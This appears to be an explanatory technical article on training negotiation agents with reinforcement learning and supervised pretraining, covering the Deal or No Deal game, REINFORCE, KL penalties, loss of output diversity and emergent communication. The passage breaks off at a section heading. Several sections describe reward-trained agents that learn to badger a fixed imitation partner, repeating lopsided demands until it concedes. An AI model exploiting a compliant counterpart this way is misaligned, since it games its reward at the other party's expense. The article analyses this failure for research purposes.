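# How negotiation agents trained by reinforcement learning fail, and what supervised pretraining changes

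## The bargaining task and the two stages of training

A negotiation agent is a computer program that exchanges offers with a person or another program and finishes with or without a deal. Researchers build these agents to advise people who are bargaining and to give them practice. Before 2017, systems that negotiated in ordinary language translated each sentence into a hand-designed logical form before choosing the next move. In 2017, a group at Facebook AI Research trained neural networks directly on the text of human negotiations, and much of the later work has used the group's bargaining game, its training procedure or both.

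Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. In a negotiation, the obvious reward is the value of the deal to the agent. Agents trained to maximise it often repeat one demand or press for lopsided deals, and some use only a handful of stock sentences. Before reinforcement learning, most designers train the agent to imitate recorded human negotiations, a step called supervised initialisation or supervised pretraining. This step changes the outcome but introduces other faults, mainly a tendency to concede too easily.

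### The rules of Deal or No Deal

In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), two players divide a small pool of books, hats and balls, between five and seven items in all. Both players see the pool, and each has a private list of what a book, a hat and a ball are worth to them. The values are random, but the whole pool is always worth 10 points to each player, every item is worth something to at least one of them, and some items are worth something to both. The players therefore cannot both score 10 in the same negotiation.

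The players take turns writing free text. When one of them signals that they have a deal, each separately enters the division they believe they agreed on. If the entries match, each player scores the value of the items they receive; otherwise, both score zero. After ten turns, the players may also end the negotiation without a deal, which gives both zero.

Lewis and colleagues paid crowdworkers to play the game and collected 5,808 dialogues over 2,236 scenarios. Each scenario is one pool with its two lists of values. The dialogues average 6.6 turns, with 7.6 words per turn, and 80.1% end in agreement.

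Researchers still use the game, with adjustments for modern language models. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives both models the rules as written instructions and makes the requirements for closing a deal stricter. One side must make a formally marked proposal and the other must explicitly accept it or repeat it exactly, so a casual "I agree" has no effect. *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the 2017 scenarios as one of its two test domains.

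### One scenario, scored by hand

*Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* (Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how the scoring works. The pool holds 1 book, 3 hats and 1 ball. For Alice, the agent in training, a book is worth 3 points, a hat 1 and a ball 4. For Bob, the partner, a book is worth 3, a hat 2 and a ball 1. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each of them (3 + 3 + 4 for Alice, 3 + 6 + 1 for Bob). Four of the possible divisions score as follows.

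| Alice receives | Bob receives | Alice's score | Bob's score | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything | nothing | 10 | 0 | yes |
| book and ball | 3 hats | 7 | 6 | yes |
| book and 3 hats | ball | 6 | 1 | no |
| book and 1 hat | 2 hats and ball | 4 | 5 | no |

A deal is Pareto-optimal when neither side can gain without the other losing. The 6-to-1 deal is not Pareto-optimal because both players would do better at 7 to 6. Alice values the ball more than three hats, and Bob values the hats far more than the ball. The 10-to-0 deal is Pareto-optimal because Bob can gain only if Alice gives something up, and every item is worth something to her.

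Pareto-optimality does not measure fairness. Seven of the sixteen ways to divide this pool are Pareto-optimal, and their scores, with Alice's first, range from 10–0 through 7–6 and 5–7 to 0–10. The 4–5 deal is nearly equal but not Pareto-optimal. Kwon and colleagues read a higher share of Pareto-optimal deals as a sign of "more equitable and compromising" negotiation. That can hold as a tendency across many deals, but the definition does not guarantee it.

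In their recorded dialogues for this scenario, an agent trained on its own score repeatedly asked for all five items, and the negotiation ended at 0 to 0. Another agent, which was also trained at intervals on human dialogues, asked for the book and the ball, and its partner agreed at once.

### Supervised initialisation: learning to imitate

The first stage of training uses only the human dialogues. Lewis and colleagues turn each dialogue into two examples, one from each player's seat. The words are the same in both. The markers that separate the turns a player wrote from the turns that player read swap places, and each example carries that player's own values. A recurrent neural network, which processes text one word at a time, then learns to predict the dialogue and the final division. Training minimises this loss:

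$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{words}}(\theta) + \alpha\,L_{\text{division}}(\theta)$$

The first part measures how badly the network predicts the dialogue:

$$L_{\text{words}}(\theta) = -\sum_{\text{examples}}\;\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{0..t-1}, g)$$

The second part does the same for the final division:

$$L_{\text{division}}(\theta) = -\sum_{\text{examples}}\;\sum_{j}\log p_\theta(o_j \mid x_{0..T}, g)$$

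$\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights of the network. The goals $g$ are six whole numbers, the count and the value of each item type; for Alice in the scenario above, they are 1 and 3 for books, 3 and 1 for hats, and 1 and 4 for the ball. The dialogue $x$ is a sequence of tokens (words and markers), $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $T$ is the last position. $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{0..t-1}, g)$ is the probability that the network gives to the token the human produced, given the goals and all earlier tokens. The final division $o$ is six numbers $o_j$, the number of items of each type that each player gets. The constant $\alpha$, which Lewis and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how much the division counts relative to the words.

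The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and falls steeply as the probability approaches zero. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the network towards what people wrote in the same position, and the network trained this way is the imitation model.

No term in the loss rewards a good deal, so a dialogue in which a player gave away nearly everything counts as much as one in which the player bargained well. In *Deal of No Deal?*, the slides of a talk on the project, Lewis says the imitation model "agrees too easily" and gives an example in which its partner claims every item and the model cheerfully agrees.

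### Reinforcement learning: training on the score

The second stage starts with two copies of the imitation model. One copy, Alice, goes on learning. The other, Bob, keeps its weights unchanged and serves as the fixed partner, a stand-in for a human counterpart. Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, set out the same arrangement as the standard recipe for the field. One round of training runs like this:

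1. The program draws a scenario and gives Alice and Bob their private values.
2. The two models take turns. Alice produces each word by sampling from its current probabilities, so it sometimes tries wordings and demands that are not the likeliest ones.
3. When the dialogue ends, both models state the division, and Alice receives its score, or zero if there is no valid deal.
4. The algorithm changes Alice's weights so that the words in a well-paid dialogue become more probable and the words in a badly paid one less probable.

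The algorithm is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 and which belongs to the family of policy-gradient methods ("policy" is the term for an agent's rule for choosing actions). It first assigns a value to every token that Alice produced:

$$R(x_t) = \gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r_A - \mu)$$

In this formula $r_A$ is Alice's final score and $\mu$ is the running average of the scores in earlier dialogues. The difference is positive when Alice did better than usual. The discount factor $\gamma$, set to 0.95, gives more weight to words near the end of the dialogue, since $T-t$ counts how many tokens came afterwards. The weights then change by

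$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{x_t \in X^A} R(x_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{0..t-1}, g)$$

where $X^A$ is the set of tokens that Alice produced, $\eta$ is the learning rate (the size of the step), and $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make that token more probable. A positive $R$ moves the weights in that direction and a negative $R$ moves them the opposite way.

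Suppose Alice has been averaging 6 points. If Bob lets her take everything, $r_A - \mu$ is 4, so the last word gets a value of 4 and a word twenty tokens earlier gets about 1.4. The difference is 1 if Alice ends with the book and the ball, and −6 if the talks fail. The formula doesn't include Bob's score, so the update would be equally strong if Alice reached 7 points by taking the ball and all three hats, which would leave Bob with 3 points instead of 6. The penalty for failure affects training only when talks fail, and how often they fail depends on how readily Bob gives in.

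Bob stays fixed because the conversations drifted away from human language when Lewis and colleagues updated both models. Facebook's *Deal or no deal*, the company's public account of the project, describes this as the agents developing their own language for negotiating. As a second safeguard, Lewis and colleagues interleaved the two kinds of training, making one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. Their whole second stage took 4,086 simulated conversations, while Chawla and colleagues ran nearly 16,000.

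Kwon and colleagues had Alice and Bob exchange dialogue acts, which are short codes for moves such as proposing one book and one ball. In their version, $x_t$ in the formulas is therefore a whole move instead of a word.

### Two meanings of "pure" reinforcement learning

Researchers apply the label "RL agent" to systems with quite different histories, and the difference decides what a reported failure is evidence of.

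In the strict sense, the agent starts from random weights and has seen no human negotiation. This setup is rare. Kwon and colleagues tried it as a side experiment with dialogue acts, and the agent's behaviour hardly changed from its random start.

In the looser and far more common meaning, the agent starts as an imitation model and from then on optimises reward alone. Kwon and colleagues' main "RL" baseline is trained this way. Human data still shapes such an agent through its starting weights and through the fixed partner, which learned from the same dialogues. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) also uses such a partner. In one of the paper's examples, the baseline agent makes the same demand for the hat and the ball three times and wins 10 points to 4.

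Lewis and colleagues' "RL" agent fits neither meaning exactly, because they interleaved human dialogues into its training until the end. Kwon and colleagues call that mixture "RL+SL", with SL for supervised learning. Both agents in their comparison of "RL" with "RL+SL" had a supervised start, so the comparison isolates the effect of continuing the supervised updates, not the effect of the supervised start.

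The label is even less clear for large language models. Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), train a buyer without supervised fine-tuning, and Wang and colleagues start their Deal or No Deal agents directly from base models. Both sets of agents have already learned the language, and presumably a good deal about haggling, from general pretraining on text, so neither starts from random weights. Wang and colleagues say they skipped supervised fine-tuning because the task lacks supervised data, although the human dialogues from 2017 are public. Their training objective also includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, so reward is not the only influence on the weights.

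### The basic measures

An agent's score is its average number of points per negotiation. Some averages cover all negotiations, with a zero for each one that fails, and others cover only those that end in a deal. The first kind of average equals the second multiplied by the agreement rate, which is the share of negotiations that end in a deal. A negotiation without a deal is a walkaway, but papers differ on what counts as one. Chawla and colleagues count any dialogue that reaches 20 utterances as a walkaway, and Wang and colleagues count a model's output as no deal if it is still malformed after two retries, so agreement rates from different papers are not strictly comparable.

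Advantage is the agent's score minus the partner's, averaged over $N$ negotiations: $\frac{1}{N}\sum (r_A - r_B)$. It is unrelated to the advantage used in policy-gradient methods. The Pareto-optimality measure is the percentage of agreed deals that are Pareto-optimal. Some researchers also report joint points, the sum of both scores.

These measures can rank two agents in opposite orders. In the scenario above, one agent might insist on everything, get it half the time and end in a walkaway the other half, while another might always settle for the book and the ball.

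| Measure | Insists on everything | Settles for book and ball |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 50% | 100% |
| Score, all negotiations | 5 | 7 |
| Score, agreed deals only | 10 | 7 |
| Advantage | 5 | 1 |
| Pareto-optimal share of deals | 100% | 100% |
| Joint points, all negotiations | 5 | 13 |

The insistent agent scores lower overall but has the higher advantage, because a walkaway hurts both sides equally and so adds nothing to the difference between their scores. It also has the higher score over agreed deals, because that measure excludes its failed negotiations. The Pareto-optimal share does not distinguish the two agents. Advantage should therefore be reported with the agreement rate.

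Perplexity measures how well a model predicts human text, regardless of how many points it scores. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each token of that text. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens, and a lower perplexity means a closer fit to human writing. Lewis and colleagues caution that a rise in perplexity after reinforcement learning need not mean worse language, since the agent may have come to prefer different moves. Perplexity also does not reliably reveal repetition, because it is calculated on human sentences, and an agent can predict those tolerably well while repeating one fluent demand in its own messages.

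## Why reward training repeats demands and what a supervised start changes

An agent that repeats one demand may simply have learned what its training rewards. The following small calculation illustrates this with invented probabilities.

### When insisting pays

Suppose an agent can follow one of two plans. It can make a fair offer worth 6 points to itself, which any partner accepts 95% of the time, so this plan earns 5.7 points on average. Or it can demand everything, worth 10 points, and repeat the demand for up to ten turns. On each turn the partner accepts with probability $a$, leaves with probability $l$, and otherwise refuses and keeps talking. The second plan then earns

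$$V = 10\,a\sum_{k=0}^{9}(1-a-l)^k = \frac{10\,a}{a+l}\left[1-(1-a-l)^{10}\right]$$

Suppose the imitation model accepts a demand with probability 0.3 each turn and never leaves. Making the demand once is worth only 3 points on average, well below the fair offer. Over three turns, the model accepts 66% of the time, so repeating the demand is worth 6.6 points, more than the fair offer. Over ten turns, it is worth 9.7. A person might instead accept with probability 0.1 each turn and leave with probability 0.2. Repeating the demand for ten turns is then worth 3.2 points, because the person leaves about 65% of the time.

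The two partners differ in two respects, and it helps to vary them separately.

| Value of repeating the demand | Partner never leaves | Partner leaves with probability 0.2 a turn |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts with probability 0.3 a turn | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Accepts with probability 0.1 a turn | 6.5 | 3.2 |

Insisting does better than the fair offer in three of the four cases. It does better even against a partner who seldom gives in but never leaves, because the agent has ten tries. The fair offer does better only against a partner who rarely gives in and often leaves.

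Delay carries no penalty in this calculation and almost none in the standard training procedure. Lewis and colleagues apply the discount factor backward from the end of the dialogue, so the closing words of a deal get the same credit whether they come on the tenth turn or the second.

### Why the imitation partner gives in

Chawla and colleagues attribute the partner's softness to its training data. Most of the recorded negotiations end in agreement, so a model that imitates them tends to agree whatever the terms. The rules probably add to this, because negotiators could not walk out until the tenth turn, and the average dialogue ended well before then.

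Chawla and colleagues give an extreme example of this habit. Bob, the imitation model, and Alice, the agent trained on reward, are dividing two books, a hat and three balls. Bob values the hat at 7 points, each ball at 1 and the books at nothing. He first proposes a split in which he keeps the hat. Alice asks for the balls and the hat, and Bob says "deal". She scores 8 and he scores 0, the same as he would have scored with no deal.

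*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the same explanation for agents that refused to make concessions. The agents' supervised partner "often agrees after a few turns of insistence", whereas people get annoyed with a counterpart who won't compromise. People who negotiated with Lewis and colleagues' agents also often preferred no deal to giving in.

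A partner that imitated the same dialogues more faithfully would probably not solve the problem, because reinforcement learning leads the agent into behaviour that is rare in those dialogues, leaving few replies for the partner to imitate. Kwon and colleagues make this argument about badgering, or repeating the same unfair proposal until the partner gives in or leaves. Ideally, the partner would punish badgering by disagreeing or ending the talks. A partner trained on a static dataset has not learned to do this, and because it is fixed, it does not learn to during the agent's training.

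Repeating demands can work against one partner but fail against another. When Chawla and colleagues paired two copies of their reward-trained agent, both kept stating what they wanted and got stuck.

### How the updates narrow the agent's language

The calculation explains why an agent prefers the greedy demand, but not why it ends up making that demand in one or two stock sentences. That repetition comes partly from how REINFORCE distributes credit.

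If a dialogue ends at 10 points, the greeting, the demand and the closing thanks all become more probable, because the algorithm credits every token with the final score. Over unlimited dialogues, the credit for an irrelevant greeting would average out, because the greeting would appear in both good and bad dialogues. In a training run of a few thousand dialogues, chance still has a large effect on which tokens get credit. The algorithm also credits a repeated demand several times in one dialogue, including for the turns on which the partner refused it. With Lewis and colleagues' discount factor and average message length, a demand made one exchange before the successful one still gets a little under half as much credit as the successful one.

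A sentence that has gained probability this way appears in more dialogues, so it has more chances to gain again. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive this loop for a simplified agent that picks one outcome from a list and adjusts a separate score for each. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$, and $d_i$ is its reward minus the agent's current average reward, then under exact gradient updates

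$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i d_i - p_j d_j$$

Each outcome's own probability multiplies its update. Of two outcomes that are equally far above average, the commoner one therefore grows faster.

The effect is large even when the rewards are identical. Suppose the agent in the illustration makes the fair offer 90% of the time and has two wordings for the greedy demand, which it uses 6% and 4% of the time. Against the imitation partner, both wordings are worth 9.7 points. If the probabilities follow the equation until the fair offer has fallen to 1%, the agent uses the first wording about 91% of the time and the second under 8%. The first wording was 1.5 times as likely as the second at the start and is now about 12 times as likely.

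Sinha and colleagues go further and call collapse unavoidable even among outcomes with equal rewards. Their equation supports this only while a lower-reward outcome remains possible. Once all remaining outcomes earn the same reward, each $d_i$ is zero and the average update stops, so only sampling noise can make their probabilities diverge. Their experiments do show the narrowing. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions, GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each sample with others from the same batch, put most of its probability on one region despite an exploration bonus. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome occurred, the agent covered all four regions, and the distance from the intended distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. The improvement was much smaller on a four-dimensional grid.

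A neural network uses the same weights to score every sentence, so an update on one sentence also changes the probability of others. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) measure this coupling by comparing the gradients of two outputs. When the gradients point in similar directions, rewarding one output also makes the other more likely. On mathematics problems, they found much stronger positive coupling between solutions that used the same method than between solutions that used different methods. If negotiation models behave the same way, rewarding one version of "I need the ball" also makes its paraphrases more likely, and the agent can settle on the demand before it settles on a wording.

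Nothing in the score discourages repeating a demand. Ten phrasings that lead to the same deal earn the same score. A garbled string scores as well as a clear sentence if the partner's network responds to both by conceding. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) addresses the same problem in language models rewarded for correct answers, using an update that spreads probability more evenly over the correct responses. He et al. saw the problem in bargaining, where their word-level agents ended up using only a few sentences. An agent that chooses among dialogue acts can't ruin its grammar in this way, but it has the same incentive to keep insisting.

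### Three uses of the human dialogues

Supervised data provides the agent's starting weights and usually trains the partner it negotiates with. It can also limit how far the agent changes during reward training.

The starting weights determine what the agent tries. REINFORCE learns only from moves that the agent samples, so a compromise that the imitation model almost never proposes will seldom be reinforced, however good it is. The starting weights also determine which of several equally good sentences is most likely at first. Once reward training begins, nothing keeps the agent close to its starting weights.

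An anchor keeps pulling. It can take the form of interleaved supervised updates or of a KL penalty, which charges the agent for moving away from a reference policy. With a reference $\pi_0$, here the imitation model, the penalised objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \sum_y \pi(y)R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $y$ is a course of action, $R(y)$ its expected reward and $\beta$ the price of deviation. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To find the best policy, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets the derivative for each $\pi(y)$ to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

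$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula predates its use in language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it from the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics through control theory to model tuning. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as a belief update, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence. For a negotiation agent, the prior is what people did in the recordings, and the evidence is what worked on the training partner.

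For example, a reference policy might make the greedy demand 10% of the time and the fair offer 90% of the time. Against the imitation partner, the demand is worth 4.0 points more than the offer. At $\beta = 4$, the exponential multiplies the odds of the demand by 2.7, from about 0.11 to 0.30, which raises its probability to 23%. At $\beta = 1$, it multiplies the odds by 56. Against the person, the demand is worth 2.5 points less than the offer, so the same formula makes the demand rarer.

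| Share of greedy demands in the best policy | Reference | $\beta = 4$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against the imitation partner | 10% | 23% | 86% |
| Trained against the person | 10% | 6% | under 1% |

A stronger anchor keeps the agent nearer to 10% in both rows, so it slows the drift, but the partner determines the direction. Tuning $\beta$ can't turn the first row into the second, because the rewards in the formula depend on the training partner. A strong anchor also has a drawback with a realistic partner, since at $\beta = 4$ the agent keeps more than half of the greedy demands it would have unlearned with a weaker anchor.

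*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that when language models are trained on human feedback, an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early at a chosen distance from the original model. At the same distance, the penalty yields more of the reward that training measures, but no more of the reward that the designers care about. In bargaining, the measured reward is the score against the imitation partner, and the reward designers care about is the score against people.

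### What an anchor protects

If two sentences have the same expected reward, the exponential in the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as in the reference model. The two wordings whose ratio drifted from 3:2 to 12:1 without a KL penalty would stay at 3:2 with one, at least in the ideal solution. A KL penalty is therefore better suited to keeping language varied than to preventing greedy demands, which earn a higher reward.

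It also suppresses behaviour that the reference rarely produces, because, as *SAGE* (2026) points out, the reference enters as a multiplier. If the imitation model had made the greedy demand 1% of the time instead of 10%, the demand's share at $\beta = 1$ would be 36% instead of 86%. A good compromise that people seldom proposed is suppressed in the same way.

Theorists disagree about whether the penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every action keeps some probability as long as the reference gives it some, and concludes that collapse can't occur. Huang and colleagues prove that a fixed penalty fails to prevent collapse once the gap between the best and second-best reward, divided by $\beta$, is large enough. Both proofs are compatible with the formula, and the dispute is over how unlikely the other actions must become before the policy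 counts as collapsed. In the illustration, the probability of the greedy demand passes 99% when $\beta$ falls to about 0.6. The fair offer still has a nonzero probability, but a user would hardly ever see it.

One weakness of the usual penalty is that it penalizes the agent for saying things the reference would not say, but penalizes it little for dropping things the reference would say. If an agent makes the greedy demand every time and the reference makes it 10% of the time, the divergence is only $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, so the penalty at $\beta = 1$ is 2.3 points and can't go higher. *ARMOR* (2026) found this asymmetry when training language models. Raising $\beta$ sharply reduced the divergence that the penalty measures, but the divergence in the opposite direction, which grows when the model abandons parts of the reference's behaviour, fell much more slowly.

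Interleaving works in that opposite direction. The supervised loss grows without limit as the agent's probability for a human sentence approaches zero, so the next supervised update strongly corrects an agent that has dropped most human phrasing. The correction restores everything in the recordings, including the readiness to agree. Kwon and colleagues describe interleaving as a regulariser that stops the agent from straying far and also reinforces the dataset's biases.

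The same biases also affect the agent through its partner, which Kwon and colleagues call a second-order effect. Dialogues full of easy agreement make an anchored agent too soft, but they make an unanchored agent too demanding because its partner rewards hard bargaining. Better anchoring can't correct the partner's biases, so Chawla and colleagues tried training against uncompromising partners.

### Loss of variety in language models

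Most of the recent evidence on narrowing comes from research on large language models. Much of it concerns mathematics and code, where a program checks the final answer and the model gets a reward if the answer is correct. The reward arrives at the end, as it does in a negotiation, but there is no other party who can concede or walk away. The experiments are therefore relevant to the narrowing of language but provide little evidence about which demand wins.

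Huang and colleagues trained models from two families, Qwen and Phi, with five training recipes, two of which included a divergence penalty. Under all five, accuracy on competition problems rose at first and then dropped abruptly. They attribute the drop to the model concentrating probability on a single solution strategy, until it no longer has enough strategies for the range of problems. Their proof requires particular relations between step size and output length, and they expect some runs to avoid the drop. The outcome is also worse than that of a stubborn negotiator, whose score against its training partner can stay high throughout training.

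GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute the collapse to the objective, whatever algorithm optimises it. When the penalty is weak, or several answers earn equal reward, the best policy under that objective concentrates on a few answers. They propose rescaling the rewards so that the best policy covers all the high-reward answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a real network often can't represent the best policy exactly. When $\beta$ is small, the nearest policy the network can reach may repeat a single valid output, so training can produce a narrower policy than the objective predicts.

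Other results suggest that the supervised stage causes more of the loss of diversity. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared published versions of Olmo 3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, after each stage of its training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The middle stage in the table trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

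| Change in variety, as a share of the base model's | Supervised stage | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning version | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruction version | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | single stage | 93% |

The reinforcement learning stage used no KL penalty and still changed the average variety by only about 5 points. The 93% figure needs caution, however, because the reward had not changed the models' accuracy much on school mathematics problems. Models trained by reinforcement learning alone got 49–61% right at the first attempt, against 56% for the base model. By contrast, when one method clearly earned the most reward, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety from the instruction version on the same problems. Bargaining against a partner that always gives in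 resembles this second case because one demand dominates.

Karouzos and colleagues link the large losses of diversity in supervised training to the breadth of the data. The reasoning version learned from the outputs of only two other models. The instruction version started from that narrowed model, trained on a wider mix of sources, and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. The trained models often expressed the same idea in many different words, so a count of distinct sentences could miss a negotiator that keeps rephrasing one demand.

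*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) found a similar effect of supervised training in board games. Language models trained on recorded moves played more accurately but lost more variety than the gain in accuracy required. Training on several optimal moves for each position, instead of one, prevented part of the loss. The games were small and involved no chance, and the experiments used mainly one family of models. Human negotiation data is limited in the same way as the single-move data, because each dialogue records only one reply at each point. Deal or No Deal has an average of 2.6 dialogues per scenario, so an imitation model seldom sees how else a person might have answered.

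## Agents trained with little or no human data

Training agents without human dialogues shows what reward alone produces. Kwon and colleagues tried starting from random weights, but their agent barely learned, so the attempt provides little evidence about this. In 2018, a group at DeepMind had more success using a game that requires no English and running about 64 million practice games, some 16,000 times as many as Lewis and colleagues ran.

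### Bargaining from scratch

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) adapts Lewis and colleagues' item-division game. The pool holds up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each agent has a private value from 0 to 10 for one item of each kind. On its turn, an agent either accepts its partner's latest proposal, which ends the game, or proposes which items it wants to keep. If neither accepts before a randomly drawn limit of four to ten turns, both score zero. Both agents start from random weights and keep learning with REINFORCE.

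The agents can communicate through two channels. The proposal channel shows each agent its partner's proposal, which is binding if the agent accepts it. The symbol channel carries strings of up to six symbols from a vocabulary of eleven. The symbols start with no meaning and commit the sender to nothing. Game theorists call messages like these cheap talk. When only the symbol channel is open, each agent still makes a proposal that determines the division if accepted, but its partner cannot see it when choosing whether to accept or continue.

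Cao and colleagues also varied the reward. A selfish agent's reward is the value of its own items, while a prosocial agent's reward is the sum of both agents' values. The table gives the joint score as a share of the highest possible, with the range covering the middle half of the results.

| Reward | Proposals only | Symbols only | Both channels | No communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.81–0.95 | 0.61–0.94 | 0.81–0.95 | 0.62–0.97 |
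| Prosocial | 0.89–1.0 | 1.0–1.0 | 0.88–1.0 | 0.93–1.0 |

Selfish agents learned to compromise when they could see each other's proposals. Each ended up with a little over half of what the whole pool of items was worth to it. With the whole pool valued at 1, the first agent settled for 0.24 less than its opening proposal and the second for 0.18 less. In one game with five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry, the first agent opened by asking for three peppers, four cherries and four strawberries, though there was only one strawberry. On its next turn, it dropped its demand for strawberries. The second agent reduced its demand from four peppers and two cherries to four peppers and one cherry.

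So agents can learn to compromise without human examples. These agents probably did so because both sides were learning. A partner that accepts lopsided proposals scores badly, and training then makes it less likely to accept them. The imitation partner in the standard method is fixed, so it doesn't learn to reject such proposals.

The compromise also depended on the random turn limit. Cao and colleagues first tried a fixed limit of ten turns. The first agent could then wait until turn nine and make a lopsided offer, and the second would score zero if it refused. These games lasted 9.99 turns on average, and the joint score fell to 0.76. People often refuse such terms, but an agent that maximises its own score has no reason to refuse a small gain on the last turn.

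When selfish agents could communicate only through the symbol channel, they proposed taking every item on every turn, and most of their messages consisted of one repeated symbol. Which agent got the whole pool varied at random. Cao and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict the agents' private values from the messages. Its predictions were 21% correct for the first agent and 25% for the second, compared with 20% for guesses made without the messages. It predicted the accepted proposals with 94% accuracy, but it did equally well without the messages because the accepted proposal was nearly always to take the entire pool.

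These agents' average joint score of 0.75 makes the outcome look better than it was. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, an item is worth 5 on average to a given agent and about 6.8 to whichever agent values it more. So if one agent takes everything, the pair still gets about 73% of the highest joint score. Agents that could not communicate scored 0.77, so the symbols did not help.

Because the partner can't see the proposal, an agent that asks for less doesn't make the partner more likely to accept. A persuasive message would help a greedy sender as much as a modest one, so the partner has no reason to believe any message. Cao and colleagues suspect that repeated games between the same agents would help, because an agent could then punish a partner whose message didn't match its proposal. Lewis and colleagues' game partly avoids the problem, because agents score zero if their final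 entries don't match.

These agents repeated one demand and one stock message, much like the dialogue agents trained on reward. They had never learned a human language, so the repetition can't have come from training that degraded their command of one.

Prosocial agents did learn to use the symbols. Their joint score averaged 0.99, compared with 0.95 without communication. The classifier recovered the second agent's values from its messages 81% of the time, but the first agent's messages revealed almost nothing. The first agent apparently used the second's messages to work out the best division. However, the code was specific to each pair. When Cao and colleagues trained one agent with several prosocial partners, each partner used the symbols differently, and the correlations between their usage ranged only from about −0.2 to 0.3.

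In the same experiments, a selfish agent's behaviour depended heavily on its partners. Two selfish agents learned to compromise with each other, but under the same learning rule, selfish agents demanded nearly everything from prosocial partners. Cao and colleagues trained one agent with a community of ten, of which either one or five were prosocial, and then tested it against the prosocial members. Selfish agents took between 76% and 100% of the pool's value, and at least 95% when each partner carried a name tag.

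### Human data before self-play or after it

*On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested whether agents can be left to invent their own code first and taught English later. The tasks are fully cooperative, so the results are evidence about language but not about greedy demands.

In the first task, a speaker describes an object with six properties, such as shape and colour, and a listener reconstructs it. The language is artificial, with one word for each value of each property. In the second, the speaker describes a photograph in English and the listener picks it out from ten photographs. Lowe and colleagues wanted a listener that understands an expert speaker of the target language, and defined six ways to combine the two kinds of training.

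| Schedule | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Self-play first | Self-play until performance levels off, then supervised updates |
| Supervised first | Supervised updates until performance levels off, then self-play |
| Random mix | A weighted coin toss picks the kind of each update |
| Alternating | Supervised start, then blocks of self-play and supervised updates |
| Alternating, speaker frozen | The same, but the speaker stops changing after the supervised start |
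| Alternating, speaker sometimes frozen | The same, but a coin toss decides whether the speaker changes |

Supervised training before self-play worked better than the reverse order. On the object task, the listener needed the fewest examples to reach 95% accuracy when it saw all of them before self-play. On the photograph task, with 10,000 examples in total, its accuracy was highest when it saw them all before self-play.

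Lowe and colleagues give three reasons for this. Two untrained agents have trouble discovering a useful code, because the listener gains nothing by attending to meaningless messages and the speaker gains nothing by writing careful ones to a listener that ignores them. When they do find a code, it usually differs greatly from human language. Later supervised training then corrects only parts of the code.

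Lowe and colleagues demonstrated the last point in a version with ten words for ten values of a single property, where the human examples covered only some of the words. An agent that saw the examples first then used self-play to work out sensible meanings for the remaining words. An agent that started with self-play corrected the words in the examples but left the others unchanged, so several words ended up with the same meaning and the code no longer worked. Even when they started from languages identical to the target except that the words were shuffled, the listener needed three times as many examples to reach 95% accuracy.

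On the photograph task, however, supervised training followed by uninterrupted self-play did much worse than schedules that kept returning to the human captions. Most blocks of self-play reduced the agents' performance in English, and the next supervised block more than made up for the loss. This supports Lewis and colleagues' use of interleaved supervised training to protect the agents' language. The alternating schedules differed little from each other, and Lowe and colleagues are unsure whether the schedules' ranking would hold in other tasks.

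### Why self-play is enough in some games

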